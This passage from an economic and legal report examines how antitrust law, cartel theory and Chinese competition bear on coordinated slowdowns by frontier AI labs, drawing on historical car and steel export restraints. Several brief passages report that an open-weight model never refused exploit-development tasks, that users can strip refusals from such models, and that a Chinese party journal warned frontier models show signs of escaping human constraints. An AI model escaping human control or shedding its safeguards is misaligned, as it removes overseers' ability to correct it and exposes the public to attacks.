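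The labs could try to distinguish their argument from that of the engineers, who thought customers would choose badly if they could compare prices. A lab might argue that a dangerous model harms people who never bought it, so competition for customers gives labs too little reason to be careful. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient toward monitored pauses that begin when a model fails a test, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. A lab could also argue that safety standards improve its product and make customers more willing to buy it. That counts as a benefit to competition, but it justifies common tests better than an agreement to slow down.

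Antitrust experts disagree about how far judges can go in weighing safety against competition. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one expert trusts the rule of reason to deal with legitimate cooperation. Another thinks the engineers' case may forbid any trade-off between safety and competition, and fears that if judges accept safety as an excuse, other industries will offer their own.

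### The carmakers' pact on pollution equipment

Car companies have already been sued over jointly slowing down a technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete over equipment that reduces air pollution. The companies had presented their work as a joint effort in the public interest. They shared patents royalty-free and, according to the government, agreed to install new devices only on a date acceptable to all.

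The government alleged three delays. In 1961 the companies allegedly decided to wait until the 1963 models to fit cars sold outside California with a device that captures engine fumes, although they could have done so a year earlier and some had been willing to. They then delayed an improved version. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to hold off on exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models.

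The last of these delays failed because in 1964 California approved exhaust devices made by independent suppliers. The approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers soon announced that they could have their own devices ready in time.

The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting anything. They accepted a court order that barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about those controls. The order also limited the joint statements they could make to regulators. Because they settled, no court decided whether their agreement was illegal per se or whether a good enough reason could have excused it.

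The subscribers can cite the case to show that the government has treated an agreement on the pace of innovation as an antitrust violation, even when no one fixed a price. The labs can answer that the carmakers delayed equipment that protected the public, whereas the labs would delay models that might endanger it. This is a strong moral difference, but it helps the labs in court only if judges are willing to consider safety. The case also shows why judges are suspicious of such cooperation, because the carmakers' agreement sounded public-spirited too, and it allegedly kept any company from moving faster than the slowest one.

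### When the government's involvement protects rivals

Encouragement from officials doesn't make an agreement legal. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support prices, in a scheme that grew out of the National Industrial Recovery Act. Part of their defense was that federal officials had known about it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials who "winked at" such a program could not make it lawful.

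A binding order gives much better protection. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, it was obeying a directive addressed to it alone, so it had made no agreement with a rival. OpenAI was less clearly forced when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but it too was dealing with the government on its own. The antitrust risk arises when officials ask several labs for the same thing and each accepts because it understands that the others will. That could turn a hub-and-spoke arrangement into an agreement among the labs themselves, as it did for the film distributors.

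Steelmakers faced this problem with voluntary export restraints, which are limits that an exporting country or its companies adopt under pressure from the importing country. In 1968 the State Department persuaded Japanese and European steel producers to limit their shipments to the United States. The producers confirmed the limits in letters to the secretary of state and renewed them in 1972. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, sued the government and the producers.

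The trial judge held that the president could ask for such limits but had no power to exempt them from antitrust law. In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), an appeals court agreed that the executive branch could negotiate the restraints. It set aside the judge's statement about antitrust because Consumers Union had dropped that claim, so the producers still did not know whether they had broken the law. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress shielded from antitrust liability the companies that had joined the steel arrangements at the State Department's request.

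By 1981, when Japan limited its car exports, both governments had learned from the steel case. Japan's trade ministry planned to give each carmaker a written limit, rather than let the companies divide the total among themselves, and to impose export licensing if necessary. Attorney General William French Smith then wrote to the Japanese ambassador that American courts would probably find that the companies were acting under compulsion from their own government and so were not violating antitrust law. His letter could not bind a court or stop a private lawsuit, but it gave the carmakers far more reassurance than the steel producers had received.

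These cases suggest that a government should set each company's limit itself and make it compulsory. The White House accord does neither, so the subscribers may have little in it to challenge. But President Trump's signature would not protect the companies if they used their regular meetings to agree on a limit.

A statute would be the safest basis for joint restraint. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a danger threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei proposed in November would work the same way, since two labs that each kept a new model out of their own research for 60 days would be following the same rule without having made an agreement with each other.

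The government can also protect voluntary cooperation without a new law. Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can invite companies to form voluntary agreements that serve national defense. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Companies then have a defense against antitrust claims if they can prove that they stayed within the approved agreement's terms. Officials run the meetings, and antitrust enforcers can attend.

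The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The agency was trying to get more goods to the people who needed them, whereas labs would use the power to hold a product back. But the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to delay models that can hack power grids might qualify. The administration would also have to initiate the agreement, and it has shown little sympathy for the labs' requests for protection.

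### How legal risk weakens private restraint

Antitrust law makes restraint harder to sustain in the repeated game because it penalizes the labs that keep to the agreement instead of those that defect. In the original example, each lab earned a profit of 10 by withholding. If the expected cost of lawsuits lowers that profit to 8, both labs need the δ of 0.83 that only the trailing lab needed before. If it lowers the profit to 6, withholding earns no more than racing, and restraint fails however patient the labs are.

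Antitrust law encourages defection in other ways. A lab could not sue a rival for breaking an illegal pact. Each member can be liable for the damage the whole group causes, so a small lab could end up paying damages to a large lab's customers. The Justice Department also offers leniency to the first member of a criminal cartel to confess, though it might never treat a safety pause as a crime.

Legal risk also makes private agreements harder to police. Felstead observes that firm commitments, notice to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause work, but would also prove an illegal agreement. The labs could reduce the risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, which Felstead considers easier to defend. But one lab's failed test would still halt its competitors' work, which looks like a joint limit on output. The labs could also share only combined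 figures, as the European cartels did through Fides, but they could not tell from a total which lab had cheated.

Cautious lawyers would therefore steer labs toward vague endorsements and small steps taken alone, which is roughly what the labs did in the autumn. Anthropic's 14-day wait and postponed training run did not depend on any rival doing the same, so they are easy to defend in court but nearly useless for holding anyone else back. The September pledges may be vague partly because of this legal problem, and not only because the labs lacked commitment.

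The labs could ask for an exemption instead. OpenAI asked Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown might be illegal, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*. Amodei had wanted only a narrow waiver, but by October AI companies were seeking a broad exemption from Congress and regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

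The administration's hostility was predictable. In September, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson had said, as a personal opinion, that when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off." He thought the regulations would protect established firms from new competitors (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a "ruse".

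Many lawyers think the labs need less legal protection than they are asking for. Most experts in the Chamber's survey opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. A letter would help with shared tests or reports of dangerous incidents. It would help less with an agreement on the pace of development, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

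Existing laws on cooperation also leave that gap. One federal law guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output, as Felstead explained in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses tied to specific dangers, limited in time and open to review. A 2015 law gives companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Rivals could perhaps use it to warn one another about a model that hacks, but not to agree on when to train new models.

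A mandate would solve more of the labs' problems than an exemption, because it would make restraint legal, punish defectors and bind domestic rivals that never volunteered. Labs can safely ask for one together, since the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that companies may jointly lobby for a law even if they hope it will hurt their competitors. The subscribers do not object to such lobbying. A lab that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown and a lab that wanted to shut out newcomers would both ask for a mandate, so the request itself is poor evidence of regulatory capture.

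### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a separate suit in San Francisco accusing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division of moving too fast, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they base their case on California's laws against unfair business practices.

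The nonprofits and the subscribers both base their cases on statements by company executives. The nonprofits quote the executives' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, while the subscribers quote their proposals for dealing with that threat. Because speaking openly about the danger now gives both groups evidence, lawyers may advise executives to say less, which would make it harder for labs to learn what their rivals intend.

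A lab could still obey the courts if both groups won, because the subscribers want to stop the labs from agreeing to slow down, while the nonprofits want to make each lab stop, with or without an agreement. A court order to halt would also give the labs much of what they lack now, since each would be obeying a judge and any lab that secretly carried on could be punished for contempt. If the five companies instead settled the nonprofits' case by jointly promising to slow down, they might give the next group of subscribers a stronger antitrust claim than *Buist*.

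For the nonprofits to win, a state judge would have to rule that developing a lawful product is an unfair business practice because of harm that has mostly not happened yet, and then supervise research at five of the world's richest companies. The suit may still influence the labs before any ruling, since the risk of a court-ordered halt makes a moderate federal law look more attractive to them. But even a complete victory would bind only the five defendants, and their competitors in China could keep training.

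## Chinese and other competitors outside the restraint

American law can't stop the leading Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot from training and selling models while their American rivals hold back. They can take the customers that American labs turn away, which makes restraint more expensive for the American labs. They can also use the time to catch up technically, which worries the U.S. government more than lost sales do.

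### How outsiders limit a cartel

Economists measure a cartel's power by how many sales it loses when it raises its price. Suppose the insiders have a share s of the market and raise the price by 1 percent. Total demand falls by ε percent, and the outsiders increase their output by η percent. (Both numbers are elasticities, which relate a percentage change in quantity to a 1 percent change in price.) The demand left to the insiders then has an elasticity of

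E = (ε + (1 − s)η) / s.

The outsiders' response is weighted by their share, 1 − s. Dividing by s turns the loss into a percentage of the insiders' own sales. The cartel's most profitable margin, the fraction of the price above the cost of supplying one more unit, is 1/E.

With ε = 1 and η = 2, insiders who hold 90 percent of the market face an elasticity of 1.33, and their profit-maximizing margin is 75 percent. If their share falls to 60 percent, the elasticity rises to 3 and the margin drops to 33 percent. A service that costs $10 to supply would sell for $40 in the first case and $15 in the second, so the insiders can lose most of their pricing power while they still hold most of the market.

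A lab that withholds its best model without cutting its price is in a similar position, because its customers get less for their money and may leave. How many do depends partly on η, and so on how many chips the outsiders have. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after launching its Kimi K3 model in July because demand had nearly exhausted its capacity, as Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Meet the American techies*. But most Chinese models are open-weight, so any cloud company with spare chips can sell access to them, and the supply of a popular one can grow much faster than its developer's own capacity.

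### Why it pays to stay outside

A joint restraint would be stronger if the outsiders joined. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, worked out when outsiders would join a cartel. In their model, all firms in an industry are identical. Some form a cartel that sets the price, and the rest sell as much as they like at that price. The cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. Each firm takes into account how its own move would change the price.

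Outsiders always earn more than cartel members because they get the higher price without cutting their output. But some size of cartel is always stable, because a member that leaves can lower the price enough to cancel the gain it expected. In an example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, the only stable size is three, however many more firms the industry has. The table shows this example for six firms, with profits scaled so that each firm would earn 125 without a cartel.

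| Firms in the cartel | Each insider earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 129 | 132 |
| 3 | 133 | 142 |
| 4 | 141 | 158 |
| 5 | 151 | 183 |
| 6 | 167 | – |

In the cartel of three, each member earns 133 and would earn 132 if it left, while each outsider earns 142 and would earn 141 if it joined. All six firms would earn more in a cartel of six, but any one of them could then earn 183 instead of 167 by leaving, and two more would gain by leaving after it.

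Chinese labs have reason to welcome American caution without copying it, since they could gain from limits that do not bind them. Stigler wrote in 1950 that firms invited to join a merger offered its promoter "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation." Companies outside the US–Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986 and American encryption controls in the 1990s stood to gain in a similar way.

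If the example has only two firms, however, both stay in the cartel, because each earns 167 inside it and would earn only 142 after leaving. A deal between two governments that each control their own labs might therefore last longer than one among a dozen companies. But the model leaves out technology. A lab that stays outside an AI restraint gains sales and also gains technical ground on its rivals, so it has even less reason to join, unless it fears a disaster that its own restraint would help to prevent.

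### How long a lead lasts

Suppose American labs are six months ahead, meaning Chinese labs need six months at their normal speed to get where the Americans are now. If the Americans slow to a fraction v of normal speed and the Chinese don't slow, the gap shrinks by 1 − v months every month. The lead then lasts 6 / (1 − v) months.

| American speed | Months until China draws level | American progress meanwhile, in months of normal work |
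|---|---|---|
| Full halt | 6 | 0 |
| Half | 12 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 24 | 18 |

In each case the Americans are six months behind their original schedule when the Chinese catch up. A gentler slowdown spreads the delay over a longer period but doesn't add to it. It follows that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, a point of Amodei's that Berkowitz quoted.

The Chinese labs' speed may change, however. If slower American labs give them less to learn from and they fall to 80 percent of normal speed, American labs working at half speed keep their lead for 20 months and gain 10 months of delay. If new customers and revenue instead push the Chinese labs to 110 percent, the lead lasts 10 months and the delay is 5 months.

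### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organization, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four months to 14. In the spring, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI also judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six months (Gordon, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, 2026).

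Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

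The best models all score well on older tests, so a gap of a few percentage points can represent many months of work. In CAISI's testing, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview scored 93. On the center's own unpublished test, in which models rewrite a program in another language, they scored 42 and 80. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on this test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. A lab can't prepare a model for questions it has never seen, so the unpublished test is probably the better measure.

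The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The British and American institutes then tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. K3 did finish the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had finished it three times in ten. Chinese labs can thus reproduce an ability quite soon but take much longer to make it reliable.

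Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the American lead "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo 2026). Even a lead of seven months, Epoch AI's average, is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain for safety research.

### What followers lose when leaders hold back

A lab that withholds a finished model can keep developing the next one at full speed, so its lead won't necessarily shrink. Published comparisons may still show it shrinking, because evaluators can't test the withheld model.

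Withholding could lengthen American labs' lead by limiting distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of another lab's model. *America First*, a newsletter article, argues that pacing American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere too. It adds that labs could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing internal development much, and so keep their lead. The article admits that this is speculation.

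Kimi K3 is the most important test of the idea so far. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert", though not necessarily illegal, methods to build K3 with the help of Anthropic's Fable. Beijing rejects such accusations as groundless. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about 18 days when K3 appeared on July 16. If Moonshot did copy Fable, a few weeks of access were enough, and a lab that wants to prevent distillation would have to avoid general release or get much better at detecting copying.

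K3's uneven abilities fit the accusation. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps in tests by the evaluation company Arena. But in 41 hacking tasks, K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation, because Fable 5's filters blocked much cybersecurity work and would have left a copier little of it to learn from. Moonshot may also have just put less effort into hacking.

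In May, Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that Chinese labs stay close behind American ones through distillation and through access to American computing power, which they get from smuggled chips and foreign data centers. According to The Decoder, the paper cited an estimate that Huawei would supply 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in this argument as well as a safety one.

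*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by late November Chinese models were at risk of falling as much as nine months behind, and attributes this partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If Ahmed is right, the American lead may have grown while OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed some of their work that autumn. Better enforcement against smuggling and copying could give the labs more time for safety than their pledges have used up.

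### The Chinese response in June and July

The main Chinese release between June 12 and July 9 was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai launched as an open-weight model on June 16, four days after the order to Anthropic. CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai must have done most of the training before the order, but it took advantage of the timing. It declared that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", and its shares rose more than 30 percent in a day, as Gordon reported. The Chinese security company 360 also launched a model that its founder called China's version of Mythos, though few Western developers seem to have adopted it.

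*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models from many companies. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6 percent two weeks later, while Z.ai's rose from zero to 6.7 percent. The article concludes that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost.

The article's figures don't show that. Anthropic's share was 19.1 percent before Fable 5 came out, so about half of the fall just reversed the gain from the launch. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, lost 4.3 points, more than Anthropic. The combined share of the Chinese companies in the data fell from about 68 percent to 66. Z.ai may have won many of its new users from other Chinese labs, and it might have won them even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale.

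Chinese models were also gaining customers long before June. They handled roughly 60 percent of American companies' traffic on OpenRouter in July, up from less than 10 percent a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Forkast, a news site, put their share of traffic at 46 percent that month and argued that companies were getting around the limits on GPT-5.6. Neither figure covers the whole market, since many large customers buy directly from the labs.

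Shares of traffic also overstate how much money the American labs lost. A million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. If these were the only two models and customers paid only for output, a 60 percent share of traffic would bring DeepSeek about 9 percent of the revenue.

Customers who switched mostly mentioned price. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said it was changing to Chinese models to cut costs. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, told Chan and O'Brien that more than 90 percent of users don't need Mythos or Fable. If so, a lab can withhold its best model and lose few customers, because most would not have paid for it. The labs would lose more if they also had to stop improving their cheaper models.

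A second restriction could still drive away more customers than the first. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, the sudden loss of Fable 5 persuaded companies to keep a second supplier ready. Customers who have already connected a Chinese model to their software can switch to it in minutes, so each surprise restriction makes customers more likely to leave after the next one.

### How allies reacted

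Institutions in about 15 countries had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing until the June order cut them off. Reactions in two of those countries, Japan and South Korea, show how allies might respond to a longer restraint. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defenses, much as the European Commission made do with GPT-5.5-Cyber. In South Korea, where the government was already sponsoring a contest to develop Korean-language models, the founder of the AI startup Upstage called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible.

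Neither reaction helped a Chinese lab directly. Japan could look to another American company because the order applied only to Anthropic. If every American lab had faced the same order, Japan would have had to do without or look outside the United States. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Gordon that governments and companies would explore models from Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, and capable Chinese models.

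National AI programs take years to build, so they matter little to a restraint of a few weeks but could matter a great deal to a long one. A government that has paid for its own model has a reason to keep selling it after American labs resume releasing theirs, and any later restraint would then need that country's agreement to cover the whole frontier.

### Supply that nobody can withdraw

Open-weight models limit what any restraint can achieve, because a restraint cannot apply to them once labs have published them. Even acting together, Beijing and Z.ai could not take GLM-5.2 out of use as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. Since January the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI.

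AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders, and a limited release like Project Glasswing relies on it. If the open models are four to seven months behind, the defenders' advantage lasts about that long, however carefully the American labs choose their customers.

The safeguards on open models are weak. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working attacks. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can also remove any refusals it has learned. Attacks are becoming cheaper too. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older Anthropic models it resembled.

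Washington has considered restricting Chinese models. That would protect American labs from some competition at home, as a tariff protects a domestic cartel. But customers in other countries could still use the models, and the restrictions would be hard to enforce against people who had already downloaded one. There was also opposition within the American industry, with Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signing an open letter in July supporting open models.

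### Whether the lead is long enough

Amodei wants to gain time for safety work without giving up the American lead. Both are possible if limits on chips and distillation also slow Chinese labs.

The AI Futures Project thinks this is far from enough. Lifland considers the lead much too short for the safety work that superintelligence requires. He wants an early American pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China was determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. That fallback is close to Amodei's position, so he and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety needs and whether to seek a deal before using up the lead.

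David Sacks's warning that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up hardly applies to the labs' own steps so far. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponed pretraining run will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this may be slightly too low. But Lifland's group estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A seven-month lead could survive that delay, though a four-month lead might not, in which case Sacks's warning would apply.

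Sacks's argument also assumes that the country that wins the AI race will be able to control what it has built. If Lifland is right that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, an American lab that wins would create much the same danger as a Chinese one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the hazard is large enough, the leader's best choice is to slow down whatever its rival does. Sacks's case is strongest if the risk of losing control is modest and the main danger is how a rival government would use the technology.

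### Whether China would join

By November, official Chinese statements about AI were expressing more worry. An essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong. Early that month, China's economic planning agency had said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

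These moves make a deal easier to imagine, but none of them limits the pace of development. The hotline the two governments agreed on in September would only let them talk in an emergency. Domestic safety standards could matter more in time, because if they cover training, Chinese officials will need some way to inspect it, which a joint restraint would also require.

China also has reasons to stay outside an agreement to withhold models. At a summit in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping championed open-source models and promised to help developing countries build up their AI. Joining the agreement would undercut that offer. Chinese labs also compete with one another, and some badly need revenue. Z.ai lost 4.7 billion yuan last year on revenue of 724 million. A company in that position gives little weight to the future benefits of restraint. Chinese labs are therefore unlikely to withhold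 models unless Beijing makes them.

IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the American government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. The two governments could start this work before either agrees to slow down. If they wait until American labs have used up their lead, China will have less to gain from a deal because it will no longer need American restraint to catch up.

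## Japan's limits on car exports to the United States, 1981 to 1994

From 1981 to 1994, Japan limited the number of cars that its companies shipped to the United States. The American government never ordered the limit, and did not ask for it in the last nine years, yet no Japanese carmaker openly broke it. This may be partly because the limit made money for the carmakers.

### How a bill in Congress led to a voluntary limit

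General Motors, Ford and Chrysler together lost $4.2 billion in 1980, according to Cohen's *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*. Fuel prices had jumped, and buyers wanted small cars. Japanese companies, which specialized in them, had raised their share of American sales to more than 20 percent. Ford and the United Auto Workers union asked the International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, for protection. The commission rejected the request three to two, because the recession and Detroit's shortage of small cars had done more damage than imports.

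That ruling left President Reagan without an easy legal way to restrict Japanese cars when he took office in January 1981. He had promised autoworkers that he would slow the imports, but he also believed in free trade. Two senators, John Danforth and Lloyd Bentsen, then introduced a bill to cap Japanese imports at 1.6 million cars a year for three years. *Reagan ponders a restriction on Japanese car imports*, in Time, described the bill as unlikely to pass but said it would keep up the pressure on Japan. Cohen thinks the bill had almost no chance of surviving a veto. But Reagan never promised a veto, and he told Japan's foreign minister that he could "probably" head off mandatory quotas if Japan limited its exports itself.

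In late April, Reagan's trade representative, William Brock, flew to Tokyo with instructions not to suggest a number. Japan's trade minister, Rokusuke Tanaka, offered a limit of 1.7 million cars for one year. Brock telephoned key senators, then said he worried that the offer would not stop the bill. The next day Tanaka offered 1.68 million, with a limit in the second year too, and Brock said the threat of quotas was over. Danforth later told the Senate Finance Committee (1984) that the bill had "led the way to voluntary restraints". The AI bills now before Congress could work in the same way even if they are unlikely to pass, as long as the president doesn't rule out signing them.

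The Japanese car industry "fiercely opposed" the limit, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Japan agrees to cut car exports*. Toyota's *Japan, U.S. Agree on Voluntary Restraints on Exports* says the industry had wanted to wait until autumn to see whether American sales recovered. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry overruled the industry to calm relations with Washington. Cohen reports a common belief that the ministry also welcomed the chance to control companies that had often ignored its advice.

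### How the ministry divided the limit

The limit of 1.68 million cars equaled Japan's average annual car exports to the United States over the two previous fiscal years and was 7.7 percent below the 1980 record, according to Sousa (1982) in *Regulating Japanese Automobile Imports*. Separate allowances for utility vehicles and for Puerto Rico brought the total to about 1.83 million.

The ministry gave each company its own limit, partly to protect the companies from American antitrust law. It based these limits at least loosely on existing market shares, according to *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1999, reproduced in part in Rysman, *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization*, 2009). The companies also had to report their exports every month, so the ministry could quickly spot any that shipped too many cars. Because the ministry set the limits,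 the carmakers didn't have to agree on how to divide the market, a source of disputes that have broken up many private cartels.

Basing limits on past sales encourages companies to sell more before the limits are set. When steel exporters expected American quotas in 1984, they rushed to increase their shipments, and imports rose from 20.5 to 26.4 percent of American steel use in one year (Crandall 1987, *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel*). Japanese carmakers had a similar reason to keep shipping cars during the recession of the early 1980s, since a company that left part of its allocation unused might get a smaller one later. AI labs that expected a limit based on their current computing power or capabilities would likewise have a reason to increase either one before the limit was set.

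Atsumi (2017), in *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles*, describes how the limit outlasted its planned end. Tanaka had said it would end by March 1984 whatever happened. Under the original plan, the second year's ceiling would rise with the American market, but the market shrank and the ceiling stayed at 1.68 million cars a year for three years. The two governments then agreed on a fourth year at 1.85 million. On March 1, 1985, Reagan announced that the United States was no longer asking for a limit. The Japanese ministry kept the limit anyway, wary of provoking another trade dispute, but raised the ceiling to 2.3 million. It lowered the ceiling to 1.65 million in 1992 and ended the limit in March 1994.

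### Why a limit can pay the companies it restrains

A company that isn't allowed to sell more cars has little reason to cut its prices, because it couldn't serve the customers it attracted. Its rival can then raise prices without losing as many buyers. Krishna (1985), in *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices*, showed that both companies can therefore earn more, even if the limit is no lower than the restrained company's existing sales.

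Krishna's model has one American and one Japanese carmaker, which sell similar but not identical cars and compete on price. Suppose that neither has any production costs, and that each sells

10 − 1.5 × its own price + its rival's price.

Without a limit, each company charges 5, sells 7.5 cars and earns 37.5, and neither can earn more by changing its price while the other still charges 5. Now suppose the Japanese company may not sell more than the 7.5 cars it already sells, and the American company considers raising its price to 7.

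- Without the limit, this would be a mistake. Buyers would switch to the Japanese company, whose sales would rise to 9.5, and the American company would sell only 4.5 cars and earn 31.5.
- With the limit, the Japanese company can't supply the extra two cars. Buyers compete for the 7.5 that are available and bid their price up to 6.33.
- Some buyers find this too expensive and go back to the American company. It sells 5.83 cars at a price of 7 and earns 40.8.

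The Japanese company will also want to raise its price, but if it charged the full 6.33, the American company would do better to undercut it, so no fixed pair of prices is stable. In Krishna's solution, the Japanese company charges a price in between, here 5.65. The American company charges 7 about 19 percent of the time and 5.22 otherwise, so its rival can't predict which. On average the American company earns 40.8 and the Japanese company 38.9, both more than the 37.5 each earned before, while buyers lose. The American company also makes slightly fewer cars on average, so a limit like this might not save any jobs.

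The government enforces the limit on one company, and the other raises its price because doing so is immediately profitable. Unlike labs in the repeated game, the two companies therefore don't depend on the threat of retaliation. Krishna calls such a limit a "facilitating practice" because it gives companies some of the benefits of collusion without an agreement between them.

A tighter limit always helps the American company in this example, but it eventually hurts the Japanese one.

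| Most cars the Japanese company may sell | American company's average profit | Japanese company's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 7.5 | 40.8 | 38.9 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 38.9 |
| 5 | 53.3 | 36.7 |
| 3.75 | 60.2 | 31.6 |

A cut of a third, to 5 cars, leaves the Japanese company worse off than it was with no limit. Japan's actual cut of 7.7 percent would be well within the range that raises the company's profit. Krishna also found that the exporter would prefer a mild limit to a tariff that reduced imports by the same amount, even if the government gave the exporter all the tariff revenue.

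Harris (1984), in *Why Voluntary Export Restraints are 'Voluntary'*, had also argued that exporters can gain from such limits. Later economists showed how much this depends on the kind of competition. If each company chooses how many cars to make, taking its rival's output as given, a limit at the rival's current output changes nothing. Karikari (1991), in *On Why Voluntary Export Restraints Are Voluntary*, found that whether exporters gain also depends on the companies' costs and on how demand responds to price. In the model in Bjorksten (1994), *Voluntary Import Expansions and Voluntary Export Restraints in an Oligopoly Model*, companies choose their production capacity before they set prices, and the limit hurts the exporting country. Krishna, in *What Do Voluntary Export Restraints Do?*, found that a limit at current sales has no effect if the two products are complements, which people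 buy together.

The theory better explains why Japan kept the limit than why it accepted one. If the carmakers had expected to profit from the limit in 1981, they probably wouldn't have fought it. They gave in because the alternative might have been worse, and learned later how profitable scarcity was.

### When the limit raised prices

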